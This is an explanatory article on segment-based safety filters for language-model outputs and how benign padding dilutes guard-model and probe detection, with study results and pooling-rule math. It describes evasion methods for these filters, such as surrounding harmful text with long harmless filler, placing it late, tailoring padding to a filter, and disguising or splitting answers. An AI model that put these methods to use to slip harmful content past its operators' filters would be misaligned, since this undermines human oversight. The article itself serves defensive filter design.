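# Multiple instance classifiers as safety filters against benign padding

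## What is a multiple instance safety filter?

A safety filter is a program that checks an AI model's output and decides whether it should reach the user. Companies that run large language models use these filters because models trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes comply anyway. Some filters are guard models, which are language models trained or prompted to judge whether a text is safe. Others are probes, which are small classifiers that take the monitored model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) as input. Both kinds typically produce a score, and the operator blocks the output if the score is too high.

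A multiple instance safety filter scores each part of an output and then combines the scores into one verdict. Suppose a user asks for a long essay on the history of industrial chemistry, and the model writes forty paragraphs. Thirty-nine could come from a school textbook, but one gives working instructions for making a toxic gas. A whole-output scorer (also called a holistic scorer) gives the entire essay a single score, which the harmless paragraphs can lower. A segment scorer scores each paragraph separately, and the simplest way to combine the scores is to block the essay if any of them is too high. Under this rule, if the filter scores each paragraph on its own, the harmless paragraphs can't offset one that scores too high.

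Padding is harmless material that someone adds around harmful content without changing the harmful content itself. Dilution is the fall in a filter's score as the harmful share of the output shrinks. Padding predates chatbots. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, described spammers who add words typical of legitimate email so that a filter mistakes spam for legitimate email. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, built a version for guard models by placing a short harmful sample inside harmless text of up to about 32,000 words. One of their remedies is the simplest form of segment scorer, which cuts the text into consecutive pieces of 64 to 512 words, runs the guard model on each piece separately, and treats the whole text as unsafe if the guard marks any piece unsafe. An operator can turn an existing whole-text guard into a segment scorer without new training,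 by changing only the text it receives.

### Bags, segments and the standard assumption

Multiple instance learning comes from a problem in chemistry. Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez (1997), in *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles*, wanted to predict whether a molecule would bind to a target site on a much larger molecule, which is how most drugs work. A molecule can take many shapes by rotating some of its internal bonds, and perhaps only one of them fits the site. Chemists can observe that a molecule is active, but not which shape was responsible. Dietterich and his co-authors compared this to a locksmith working out what kind of key opens a supply-room door when the staff hand over whole key chains and won't point out the right key. On a task of predicting which molecules smell of musk, their best algorithm tried to identify the responsible shapes and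 made 89% correct predictions, while algorithms that ignored the multiple instance problem did very poorly.

In the vocabulary that grew out of this work, the key chain is a bag and each key is an instance. For a safety filter the bag is the whole output, and an instance is a segment: any piece of the output that gets its own score. Dietterich and colleagues also stated the rule that later authors call the standard assumption. A bag is positive if and only if at least one of its instances is positive. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, write it compactly. Let $y_k$ be 1 if segment $k$ is harmful and 0 if it is not. Then the label of a bag with $K$ segments is

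$$Y = \max(y_1, \dots, y_K).$$

A harmful label on a bag means that at least one of its segments is harmful but doesn't identify which, while a harmless label means that all of them are harmless.

Training usually uses only $Y$, called a bag-level label, and not the individual $y_k$. Bag-level labels are easier to collect because a reviewer can mark an answer as harmful without highlighting the harmful sentences. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) trains probes for Anthropic's Claude models on such labels. Each label covers an entire exchange between user and model, but the trained probe has to give a prediction at every token (a word or fragment of a word) while the model is still writing its answer. *Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) adopts the multiple instance framing by name. It treats a model's output as the bag and each token's hidden state as an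 instance, on the grounds that a harmful answer consists largely of neutral words.

A filter can learn from bag-level labels without deciding by segments, and vice versa. For example, the chunked guard of Chen and colleagues decides by segments but doesn't learn from bags. Resistance to padding depends mostly on how the filter reaches one verdict from many segments.

The standard assumption fits harmful outputs less well than it fits molecules. The shapes of a molecule are alternatives, and one of them does the binding. The paragraphs of an output are all present together, in order, and a reader interprets each in the light of the others. Ilse and his co-authors assume that instances have no order and don't depend on one another, which isn't true of any essay. Sometimes the label belongs to the whole collection. *Multiple Instance Learning*, a survey by Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues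 (2016), gives the example of detecting a traffic jam in a picture of a road, where every car counts as evidence but one car is not a jam. The survey uses the name "collective assumption" for all rules under which more than one instance determines the label.

Li and Zhan already move in that direction by defining an output as harmful when "a sufficient number" of its tokens carry harmful signals. This seems unavoidable when the segments are tokens, since hardly any single token is harmful by itself, though a paragraph of synthesis instructions can be. So the standard assumption becomes less plausible as the segments get smaller, and whether it holds depends partly on how the designer divides the output.

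### What can be a segment

In text, a segment may be a token, a sentence, a passage or a paragraph. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guard models in which one version judges the whole response once it is finished, and a streaming version labels each token safe, unsafe or controversial as it appears. *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) treats each email as a bag of segments and classes it as spam if any segment is spam. Its simplest method cuts the message in half, because spammers usually put the good words at the beginning or the end. Another method uses segments that need not be continuous. It sorts the words into spam-like, neutral and legitimate-looking segments, so a spammer gains nothing by moving the good words around.

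Carbonneau and colleagues write that the instances in an image can be squares of a regular grid, regions found by segmentation software, candidate boxes around objects, or single pixels. A video can be divided into shorter clips, and they note that multiple instance classifiers have been used to recognise video scenes unsuitable for children.

The size of a segment affects how concentrated the evidence is. A harmful paragraph of 100 words makes up 1% of a 10,000-word answer, but 78% of a 128-word segment that contains all of it. If segments have a fixed length regardless of paragraph breaks, a boundary can split the paragraph in half. Each of the two segments then contains only 50 harmful words, or 39% of its text, and each half may also make less sense than the whole paragraph. Overlapping segments reduce this problem, but there are more of them to score.

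### Scoring a segment alone or in context

A second design choice is whether to give the classifier context when it scores a segment. Isolated scoring uses only the segment, while contextual scoring also uses some of the surrounding text, such as the earlier part of the answer or the user's question.

The difference matters whenever a segment uses harmless words to convey a harmful meaning. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who got a model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". A filter that receives only the output gets a text about flavourings. Their exchange classifier checks the response in batches of tokens as the model generates it, and also receives the conversation, so it may detect what the flavourings really are.

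Probes are usually contextual, even when not designed to be, because a language model's activation at a given token reflects the text before that token. In the common kind of model that processes text from left to right, the activation does not reflect the text after the token. Padding placed before a harmful paragraph can therefore change the scores of the tokens inside the paragraph, but padding placed after it cannot.

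If a chunked guard scores each piece in isolation, padding cannot affect a harmful piece's score unless it falls inside that piece or shifts the cuts so that they split it. It also means the guard cannot use the surrounding text to detect a disguise. Giving the classifier that context fixes this weakness but makes it vulnerable to padding again, because the surrounding text can then lower a piece's score as well as raise it.

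### Two kinds of adversary

How much any of this helps depends on what the attacker can do. The weaker of two adversaries can only add. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, define this adversary precisely for Android malware. Their detector represents an app as a set $S$ of extracted features, such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls. The attacker may graft slices of code from harmless apps into a malicious one, producing a new set $S'$, on condition that

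$$S \subseteq S'.$$

Because the attacker can only add content, everything the detector could find before the attack is still there afterwards. This restriction is natural for malware, since deleting content may break the malicious behaviour. Herzog and his co-authors acknowledge that removal and obfuscation are still feasible, but they put both out of scope.

In the language model setting, the additive adversary gets the harmful paragraph into the output word for word, surrounded by as much harmless text as they like. Unlike a malware author, this attacker does not normally write the output, so they have to write a prompt that gets the model to put the answer inside a long, dull text.

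The stronger adversary can also rewrite, split or disguise the harmful part. Cunningham and colleagues found attacks of this sort that got past the previous generation of Anthropic's classifiers. In some, the attacker scattered fragments of a harmful request through a codebase and told the model to reassemble them. In others, the model answered in riddles and metaphors, or put extra characters between the letters. The standard assumption can be false under these attacks, because there may be no segment that is harmful on its own.

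Disguising an answer tends to make it less accurate, though. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while applying two attacks that combined splitting with obfuscation. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and to 49% under the other. Padding presumably reduces accuracy much less, since the model can write its answer in plain language and then move on to another subject. The additive adversary is therefore worth defending against even though a stronger one exists, because a filter that defeats padding pushes attackers towards methods that tend to degrade the answer. This benefit is uncertain, because the loss of accuracy varied between the two attacks and someone may find a disguise that does very little damage.

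### Error rates and the design question

A filter flags outputs that score above a threshold and passes the rest. The false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that the filter flags. The miss rate, which many papers call the false negative rate, is the share of harmful outputs that it passes, and recall is one minus the miss rate. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate but raises the false positive rate.

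Harmful outputs are rare, so a filter is useful only if its false positive rate is very small. If a service produces a million harmless outputs and a hundred harmful ones, a filter with a false positive rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 20% stops 80 of the harmful outputs and 1,000 of the harmless ones. With a false positive rate of 1%, it would stop the same 80 harmful outputs but 10,000 harmless ones.

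*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this imbalance when setting thresholds for probes that detect cyber-attack requests in prompts to Google's Gemini. It gives false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of misses.

Recall alone is not enough to compare filters, because a filter that flags everything has perfect recall. If a whole-output scorer and a segment scorer use the same threshold, the segment scorer will probably catch more harm merely because it has more chances to flag each output, and it has those extra chances on harmless outputs too. Under the any-segment rule, one wrongly flagged segment is enough to misclassify a harmless bag, as Carbonneau and colleagues point out, and a longer output has more segments that could be wrongly flagged. A fair comparison gives each design its own threshold, chosen so that both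 flag the same share of harmless outputs. Cunningham and colleagues took a similar approach when they compared classifiers under attack. They first set the thresholds so that each system refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

When such a comparison concerns padding, the harmless outputs must be long, because a threshold that gives few false alarms on short replies may give many on a fifty-page report. Kramár and colleagues test this separately, with harmless coding prompts that average more than 900,000 tokens.

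Segment scoring is the better design if it misses fewer padded harmful outputs than whole-output scoring at the same false positive rate on long harmless outputs, and if the operator can afford to run it. There is little room for extra cost. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the previous generation of Anthropic's classifiers added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic, which was enough to limit where the company could deploy them.

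## How much does benign padding weaken filters that score the whole text?

Padding makes a typical openly available guard model miss most of the harmful samples it would otherwise flag. Chen and colleagues measured this in August 2026 with 15 configurations of such models. They took about 15,200 short samples, labelled safe or unsafe, from 17 safety benchmarks and placed each one inside text from English Wikipedia. Some samples are user prompts, and others are model responses with the prompt attached. The padded texts run from 256 to 32,768 words, and the sample is at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between. The researchers ran a set of guard models over every Wikipedia passage and discarded any passage that any of them flagged, to keep harmful content out of the padding.

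On average, the configurations flagged 73% of the harmful samples at 256 words, 61% at about 1,000, 44% at 4,000, 31% at 16,000 and 23% at 32,000. More than half of the drop had occurred by 4,000 words, so an attacker doesn't need book-length padding. The share of harmless samples that the guards correctly passed changed by 1.3 points. At 32,000 words, the average configuration flagged 23% of the texts that contained a harmful sample and 12% of those that didn't, so a flag is weak evidence of harm.

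The models differ widely from the average. This table shows the percentage of harmful samples each model flagged at four lengths. The last column shows the percentage of harmless samples it passed at the greatest length. "Strict" means the label "controversial" counts as unsafe.

| Guard model | 256 words | 4,096 words | 16,384 words | 32,768 words | Harmless passed, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
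| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7 | 81.3 | 78.6 | 68.9 | 79.9 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9 | 87.0 | 74.4 | 50.3 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9 | 80.0 | 62.8 | 33.5 | 95.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B (strict) | 84.6 | 68.7 | 27.6 | 18.4 | 95.2 |
| Llama Guard 4-12B | 55.5 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 98.6 |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4 | 13.7 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 56.9 |
| Mean of all 15 | 73.1 | 43.8 | 31.2 | 23.0 | 88.0 |

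WildGuard's score fell from 86% to almost nothing, but dilution isn't the only reason. At 32,768 words, about 40% of its outputs were not readable verdicts, and the scoring counts each of those as wrong. An operator could instead block any text that gets no readable verdict, which would catch some of the harmful texts but also block harmless ones.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard lost only 15 points. It is the largest model in the test, but size alone can't explain its robustness, because the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 did worse than the 7-billion-parameter PolyGuard at every length. Writing out reasoning doesn't seem to be enough to make a guard robust either, since NemotronReasoning and GuardReasoner do so and lost 63 and 44 points.

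Perhaps surprisingly, padding weakened the token-by-token Qwen3Guard-Stream more than the whole-text Qwen3Guard-Gen. This may be partly because Stream scores only responses token by token, and nearly two thirds of the samples in the padding test are prompts. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes one output layer that scores the user's prompt and another that scores each token of the response.

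The model also learned to score each token based on all the text before it, which in a padded text can be thousands of words of Wikipedia. This follows from how the Qwen team made the training labels. They cut each unsafe response off after every token and had several language models continue it. They then looked for the first token at which at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a separate model judged the text so far to be unsafe.

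### Dilution or length?

Padding lengthens a text and shrinks its harmful share. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues built 8,800 further texts by repeating the harmful sample until it filled the target length, which kept the harmful share at 100%. With repetition, average recall fell about 18 points, from 85% at 256 words to 68% at 32,768 words. With harmless filler, which also dilutes the harmful content, it fell about 51 points, from 76% to 25%. (The 76% and 25% figures differ a little from the averages above because they count each version of Qwen3Guard once, in strict mode.)

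This is good evidence that dilution causes most of the drop in recall, but the control isn't perfect. A 100-word sample has to appear more than 300 times to fill 32,768 words, so a guard that misses one copy can still detect any of the hundreds of others. The repeated texts may therefore understate the effect of length. A cleaner test is hard to design because a fixed harmful passage can become a smaller share of the text only if the text around it grows. When Chen and colleagues grouped the padded texts by harmful share, recall on responses was 83.5% where at least half of the text was harmful and 33.6% where less than 0.5% was. For prompts, the figures were 73.7% and 31.7%.

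Much shorter padding can also weaken guards. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) studied retrieval-augmented generation, a common design in which a program looks up documents and adds them to the user's question before the model answers. The study added five Wikipedia extracts to each of 6,795 harmful questions and compared five guards' verdicts with and without the extracts. On average, the extracts changed a guard's verdict on 11% of the questions and raised the miss rate by 7.3 points. When the guards judged model responses instead, with the extracts still in the question, 8% of verdicts changed.

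Most of these changes appeared with a single extract, and going up to ten added few more. She and colleagues conclude that raw length is unlikely to be the main cause. The harmful question's smaller share of the text is also hard to accept as a simple explanation, since ten extracts dilute a question far more than one does. They suggest a "benign-context bias", in which the presence of ordinary informative text pushes a guard towards "safe". The extracts had the same effect on harmless questions, where they reduced false alarms. Both bias and dilution may be real. The first few hundred words of filler might change what kind of text the guard treats the input as, and the following thousands might then dilute the harmful part. Ten short extracts are too few to show the second effect clearly.

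Telling the guards to ignore retrieved documents reduced the number of changed verdicts for all five guards on responses and for three of the five on questions. However, for four guards judging questions, a larger share of the remaining changes were from right to wrong. Letting GPT-OSS-120B reason for longer reduced the changes by only about 0.5 to 1.5 points.

Dilution affects general-purpose language models as well as guard models. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) tested three such models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They mixed harmful and harmless sentences from social media into numbered lists and asked each model for the numbers of the harmful ones. Adding harmless sentences while keeping the number of harmful ones fixed reduced both recall and precision, the share of flagged sentences that are harmful. The main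 tests used lists of 600 to 6,000 tokens, and the pattern continued up to 30,000 tokens in the two models that could take lists that long.

With the length fixed instead, both recall and precision rose as the harmful share went from 5% to 50%. A score that gives equal weight to harmful and harmless sentences stopped improving at a share of about 25%, because above that the models wrongly flagged more of the harmless ones. At the same length and share, the models found explicit abuse more easily than implied abuse. They estimated the number of harmful sentences fairly well even when they picked out the wrong ones.

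Ghorbanpour and Fraser count every harmful sentence that the model fails to list, so these figures aren't miss rates for a filter. A filter that blocks a text if any part of it is harmful needs to find only one harmful sentence. A model that finds 25 of 50 harmful sentences has a recall of 50% in their test, but it would still block the text. The result matters most for texts with only one or two harmful sentences, because missing one sentence can then let the whole text through.

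### How filler changes a guard's verdict

Chen and colleagues traced the failure to the attention mechanism in six of the guards. A guard model reads the whole text and computes its verdict at the last position of the input. At that position, each attention head (a component that moves information between positions) spreads a fixed total of attention over all the earlier tokens. Every filler token gets some of this attention, which leaves less for the harmful passage.

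As the texts grew from 256 to 32,768 words, attention from the last position to the harmful passage, averaged over all heads and layers, fell by a factor of between 3.0 and 5.1. The texts grew 128-fold, so attention fell much less than it would have if the guards had spread it evenly. The guards still picked out the harmful passage, but not strongly enough. In the texts made of repeated harmful samples, attention to the harmful content rose.

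The next step is the margin between the two possible verdicts. A guard computes a raw score, called a logit, for each word it could output, and it says "unsafe" if the margin

$$m = \ell_{\text{unsafe}} - \ell_{\text{safe}}$$

is positive. With harmless filler the average margin on harmful samples shrank in all six guards, and for several of them much of the distribution moved below zero. With repeated samples most margins stayed stable or grew slightly.

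The researchers tested whether attention, margin and recall fall together only because each falls with length. Across 48 combinations of guard and length, attention still correlated with margin (0.65) and margin with recall (0.83) after they statistically removed the effect of length. They describe this as consistent with a causal chain but not proof of one, since an unmeasured factor could affect all three.

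Experiments that hid parts of the text from the guards give stronger evidence. At lengths from about 8,000 to 32,000 words, the six guards flagged 47.8% of the harmful samples when they could attend to the full text. When the researchers left only the harmful passage and the guard's standard instructions visible, the guards flagged 70.2%. When the researchers replaced the visible harmful passage with the same amount of random filler, the guards flagged 24.0%. So the guards did better because the filler around the harmful passage was hidden, not simply because they had less text to process. The 24.0% also shows that some flags on long texts have nothing to do with the harmful passage, since the guards couldn't see it.

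The second intervention changed the attention directly. In each guard, a small number of heads attend much more densely to the harmful passage than to the filler at every length. The researchers took the top 5% of heads by this measure and multiplied their attention to the harmful passage by 2, 4 and 8, which raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points. Making the same change to an equal number of randomly chosen heads slightly lowered recall. This supports the claim that attention contributes to the failure, but even the 6.4-point gain is less than a third of the gain from hiding the filler. The filler may also reduce recall through the other 95% of heads, or by altering how the model represents the harmful passage before the last position attends to it.

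### Does splitting the text restore detection?

If dilution causes the misses, cutting the text into pieces should undo much of the damage. Chen and colleagues tested their chunked guard against a method that leaves the text whole. The second method, attention-head sharpening, changes the heads that attend most densely to harmful passages. A head normally turns its raw scores $z_j$ for the tokens into attention weights $a_j$ that sum to one. Sharpening divides the scores by a number $\tau$ below 1 first:

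$$a_j = \frac{\exp(z_j/\tau)}{\sum_i \exp(z_i/\tau)}.$$

With $\tau = 0.5$, a token that used to get twice as much attention as another now gets four times as much. This intervention requires access to the guard's internals, but unlike the earlier one, it doesn't require knowing where the harmful passage is.

Both methods ran behind a router. The router keeps the original guard's verdict if it is "unsafe". Otherwise it sets a piece size or a value of $\tau$, or applies neither method, depending on the length of the text and whether it is a prompt or a response. The researchers fitted these settings on part of their own padded texts and kept them fixed afterward. The chunked results below are therefore for a whole-text guard with a segment scorer as backup.

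Two of the five test sets, MSJ and NINJA, consist of long attack prompts. Two others, Qwen3G-long and RShield-long, contain model responses padded with Wikipedia text. MSJ and NINJA contain only harmful texts, so their figures are recall. The other figures are F1 scores, which are high only if precision and recall on the harmful class are both high. All figures are percentages averaged over six guards.

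| Test set | Measure | Original guard | With chunking | With sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded samples (held-out part) | F1 | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 |
| MSJ | Recall | 73.6 | 100.0 | 79.8 |
| NINJA | Recall | 65.0 | 81.3 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3G-long | F1 | 51.8 | 78.5 | 71.4 |
| RShield-long | F1 | 53.6 | 76.0 | 68.8 |

Chunking added 21.8 points on average and sharpening added 12.6. On the padded samples, the original guards' F1 fell from 82.7% at 256 words to 40.2% at 32,768, but with chunking it fell only from 85.0% to 79.4%. Most of the gain didn't depend on the router, since a single fixed configuration raised the average over the five sets from 61.8% to 82.2% and the full router raised it to 83.6%. Pieces of 128 words worked best at most text lengths, but for 256-word texts every piece size did slightly worse than leaving the text whole.

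Chunking helped some guards much more than others. The two Nemotron guards improved by about 40 points each, but Qwen3Guard-Gen improved by only 1.8 points and PolyGuard got 0.1 points worse. Both already scored about 80% on the padded samples without chunking, so they had less room to improve. Qwen3Guard-Gen's scores on the two sets of padded responses didn't change, presumably because the router didn't split them. PolyGuard's scores on those sets fell slightly.

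Chunking raised the average for another guard, YuFeng-XGuard, by 22.7 points, mostly because its recall on MSJ rose from 10.6% to 100%. This gain looks larger than it should, because the low starting recall came from unreadable outputs, which were 88% of its answers on MSJ. On the other four sets, its average gain was 6 points. MSJ is also poor evidence about padding in general, since the material around its requests is itself harmful.

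None of these comparisons use equal false positive rates. The chunked guards produced more false alarms on the main test than the original ones, so some of their gain could come from flagging more texts overall, whether harmful or not. F1 gives these false alarms too little weight, because more than half of the padded samples are harmful. The researchers also didn't try the simplest alternative, which is to keep the whole-text score and lower the threshold for long texts. This may work for some detectors. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) restored detection this way for a probe that averages scores over tokens. For guard models, success depends on whether padded harmful texts still score higher than padded harmless ones, which recall at a fixed threshold can't show.

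A smaller test from March 2026 found a similar benefit from splitting the input. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, placed each of 94 hateful texts second of four passages. The other three were ordinary news passages of 250 to 350 words. They asked nine language models to translate the combined text, with one of four safeguards checking it first. The safeguard received either the whole text or pieces of at most 300 words.

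The researchers measured how often the translating model produced harmful text. This rate is a minimum for the safeguard's miss rate, because the model can translate only what the safeguard lets through. The minimum is most informative when the translating model rarely refuses. With Qwen3 translating, harmful translations appeared for 94% of the wrapped texts when the original Llama Guard screened the input, 98% with Llama Guard 2 and 79% with Llama Guard 3. Without the news passages, the rates were 5%, 0% and 0%. Splitting the wrapped texts reduced the rates to 34%, 17% and 3%.

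The harmful text made up very roughly a fifth of each input, a milder dilution than in the longest texts of Chen and colleagues. Even after splitting, the older guards stayed well above their original rates, probably because cuts at fixed lengths often leave the harmful text in two pieces or mixed with news. Chu and colleagues didn't run harmless inputs through the split check, so they couldn't measure how often it raises false alarms.

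The fourth safeguard, OpenAI's Moderation API, held up much better. Harmful translations got through for 5% of the wrapped texts when it checked them whole and 1% when it checked the pieces. The test favored it, though, because Chu and colleagues had used the same API to select the harmful texts, so the test contains only texts that it flags when they stand alone. Even so, its result and that of GPT-OSS-SafeGuard suggest that a whole-text filter can withstand a fair amount of padding.

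Chu and colleagues also varied input length and the harmful text's share of the input separately to test whether the translating models themselves would refuse. Repeating a harmful text had little effect on most of the six models. Reducing its share of a 1,000-token input from 100% to 10% raised the rate of harmful translations by 29 to 49 percentage points in four of them. This agrees with the repetition test on guard models, and it means that padding can weaken a model's own refusals at the same time as it weakens the filter.

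Splitting a text into sentences can make a model flag too many of them. When Llama 3 judged each sentence alone in Ghorbanpour and Fraser's tests, it found 89% of the hateful sentences in a hate speech collection, but it flagged 71% of all sentences when only 38% were hateful. In longer lists, it found a smaller share of the hateful sentences, but its estimate of how many were hateful was more accurate. The surrounding text that hides harm can also make a model less likely to over-flag.

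### How close is synthetic filler to a real attacker?

In some ways these tests are harsher than a real attack on an output filter. The harmful responses in Chen and colleagues' source benchmarks average between 60 and 272 words, depending on the benchmark, but someone who wants usable instructions for a dangerous procedure may need a much longer answer. To bring a harmful passage of 1,000 words below 0.5% of the text, an attacker would have to get the model to write more than 200,000 words. For outputs, the losses at moderate dilution are probably more relevant, and these are still large.

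The researchers also inserted prewritten harmful passages into prewritten filler, whereas a real attacker has to get a model to write both. Chen and colleagues list their use of constructed samples as a limitation and call for data from natural interactions. None of these tests measured how often a model will write a long harmless text with a harmful section inside it, or how good that section is.

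The choice of filler matters less than one might expect. When Chen and colleagues replaced English Wikipedia with real chatbot conversations, program code or Chinese Wikipedia, the average recall of six guards fell by 41, 35 and 33 points respectively between the shortest and longest texts. Filler on the same topic as the harmful sample made it about 2 to 4 points easier to detect than random filler did. This is mildly reassuring, since an attacker who wants a coherent document will tend to stay on topic. In NINJA, where a language model wrote the filler, the same six guards flagged 65% of attacks averaging about 4,600 words, compared with 53% of Wikipedia-padded samples at 4,096 words. The harmful requests differ between the two sets, so the gap may not come from the filler, but these results show no sign that Wikipedia padding is unusually easy for guards to handle.

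The tests also overstate how well the filters would work against an attacker, because they average over positions and an attacker can choose one. On padded prompts of about 16,000 words, guards detected harmful samples at the very start or end 31 points more often than those further inside. On responses the difference was 18 points, and harmful samples were easiest to detect at the start at every length. Ghorbanpour and Fraser also found detection easiest at the start and hardest at the end in most of their tests. An attacker who asks for the harmful part after a long harmless opening would therefore probably evade most guards more often than the average figures suggest.

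These experiments also didn't tailor the padding to the filter. Chen and colleagues chose passages that guards classify as safe, but a determined attacker could search for the passages that lower a particular guard's score the most, or adjust the padding so that a chunked guard splits the harmful text.

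## How can segment scores be combined into one verdict?

Pooling is the step that turns many segment scores or representations into one. The any-segment rule follows directly from the standard assumption, but it is only one form of pooling.

To see how much the choice of pooling rule matters, suppose a filter scores each segment from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). In a text of 10 segments, one scores 0.95 and the rest score 0.02. An attacker then pads the text to 1,000 segments, and the added ones also score 0.02. Real harmless segments would get varying scores, and a filter that scores segments in context might also lower the harmful segment's score. The example ignores both effects so that only the pooling rule affects the result.

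### Rules with fixed formulas

Let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be the segment scores and $S$ the pooled score. Mean pooling is the ordinary average:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i.$$

In the example, the mean falls from 0.11 to 0.021. A text with 1,000 harmless segments and no harmful one would score 0.020. Lowering the threshold can't help much, because the scores of real harmless texts surely differ by more than 0.001.

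Max pooling keeps the highest score:

$$S = \max(s_1, \dots, s_n).$$

The result is 0.95 at both lengths. Comparing the maximum with a threshold is equivalent to the any-segment rule, so the chunked guard of Chen and colleagues effectively uses max pooling. The disadvantage is that the highest score of a harmless text also tends to rise with length.

A top-k mean averages the $k$ highest scores. If $s_{(1)}$ is the highest score, $s_{(2)}$ the next highest and so on, then

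$$S = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} s_{(j)}.$$

With $k = 5$, the example scores 0.21 at both lengths, which is much lower than 0.95 but still ten times the score of a harmless text. Padding doesn't change the score only because $k$ is fixed. If the designer averages the top 10% of segments instead, padding increases the number of segments in the average, and the score falls from 0.95 to 0.03.

Noisy-or treats each score as the probability that its segment is harmful, and computes the probability that at least one of them is:

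$$S = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - s_i).$$

The padded text scores almost exactly 1, up from 0.96, but so does a long harmless text. Ten segments that each score 0.02 give 0.18, a hundred give 0.87, and a thousand give a score within two billionths of 1. The formula assumes that segments are independent, which they aren't in an essay. It also needs very accurate small probabilities, because an error of 0.01 per segment adds up to a large error over 1,000 segments.

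Log-sum-exp is a smooth compromise between the mean and the maximum, which a number $r > 0$ controls:

$$S = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{r s_i}\right).$$

A large $r$ brings the combined score close to the maximum segment score, and a small $r$ brings it close to the mean. With $r = 10$, the example's score falls from 0.72 to 0.27 as padding lengthens the text from 10 segments to 1,000. Some versions omit the factor $1/n$. The harmful text then stays at about 0.95, but the score of a harmless text rises from 0.25 with 10 segments to 0.71 with 1,000. Including the factor prevents this rise, but it also lets padding lower the score of a harmful text.

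Linear softmax is a weighted average in which each segment's weight is its own score. Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions*, write it as

$$S = \frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{\sum_i s_i}.$$

Padding still sharply lowers the score, even though each harmless segment has a weight of only 0.02. The weights of 999 harmless segments add up to about 20, against 0.95 for the harmful segment, and the score falls from 0.80 to 0.06.

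The last of the fixed rules uses the order of the segments. It averages the scores in every window of $M$ consecutive segments and keeps the highest average:

$$S = \max_{t \ge M}\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} s_{t-k}.$$

With $M = 5$ the example gives 0.21 at both lengths, the same as the top-5 mean. The two rules differ when several high scores are far apart. Five such segments at 0.95 give a top-5 mean of 0.95 but a window score of only 0.21, whereas five in a row give 0.95 under both rules. Windows suit tokens well because a harmful passage is normally a run of words, while harmless sentences often contain a single alarming word. One of the Gemini probes of Kramár and colleagues takes a learned weighted average within each window, then the maximum over windows.

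A designer also has to choose whether to average the scores or their logits, where the logit of a score $s$ is $\ln(s/(1-s))$. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) averages logits in windows of 16 tokens. Averaging logits gives more influence to scores very close to 0 or 1. In the example, averaging logits over a window of five and converting back to a score gives 0.07 instead of 0.21, because four very confident "harmless" scores outweigh one fairly confident "harmful" score. Max pooling gives the same verdict with scores or logits.

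### How much weight can attention give to one segment?

In attention pooling the network learns how much weight each segment should get. It computes an attention logit $z_i$ for each segment, turns the logits into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{z_j}}, \qquad S = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i s_i.$$

Ilse and colleagues compute $z_i$ from $h_i$, a list of numbers that represents segment $i$ inside the network. Their basic version is

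$$z_i = w^\top \tanh(V h_i),$$

where training sets the matrix $V$ and the vector $w$, and the function $\tanh$ squeezes each entry into the range from −1 to 1. This function is nearly a straight line for inputs between −1 and 1, which could prevent the network from learning complicated relations. Gated attention therefore multiplies each entry by a second learned quantity between 0 and 1:

$$z_i = w^\top\big(\tanh(V h_i) \odot \mathrm{sigm}(U h_i)\big).$$

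Here $U$ is another learned matrix, $\mathrm{sigm}$ is the sigmoid function, which maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication.

The effect of padding follows from the formula for the weights. Suppose the harmful segment's attention logit is $g$ higher than that of every harmless segment, and the harmless segments all have the same logit $z$. The harmful segment's weight is

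$$a = \frac{e^{z+g}}{e^{z+g} + (n-1)e^{z}} = \frac{e^{g}}{e^{g} + n - 1}.$$

With $g = 5$, $e^g$ is about 148. The weight is 0.94 with 10 segments and 0.13 with 1,000, so the pooled score falls from 0.90 to 0.14. Gated attention gives the same figures for the same gap, because it changes only how the network computes the logits.

Solving for $g$ shows what gap the network would need to keep a given weight:

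$$g = \ln(n-1) + \ln\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

To keep the harmful segment's weight at 0.94 as the text grows from 10 segments to 1,000, the gap has to rise from 5 to 9.7. For the segment to get half the total weight, the gap has to be 6.9 at 1,000 segments and 13.8 at a million. Each tenfold increase in length adds only about 2.3 to the required gap, so attention that separates harmful from harmless segments very sharply could tolerate a lot of padding.

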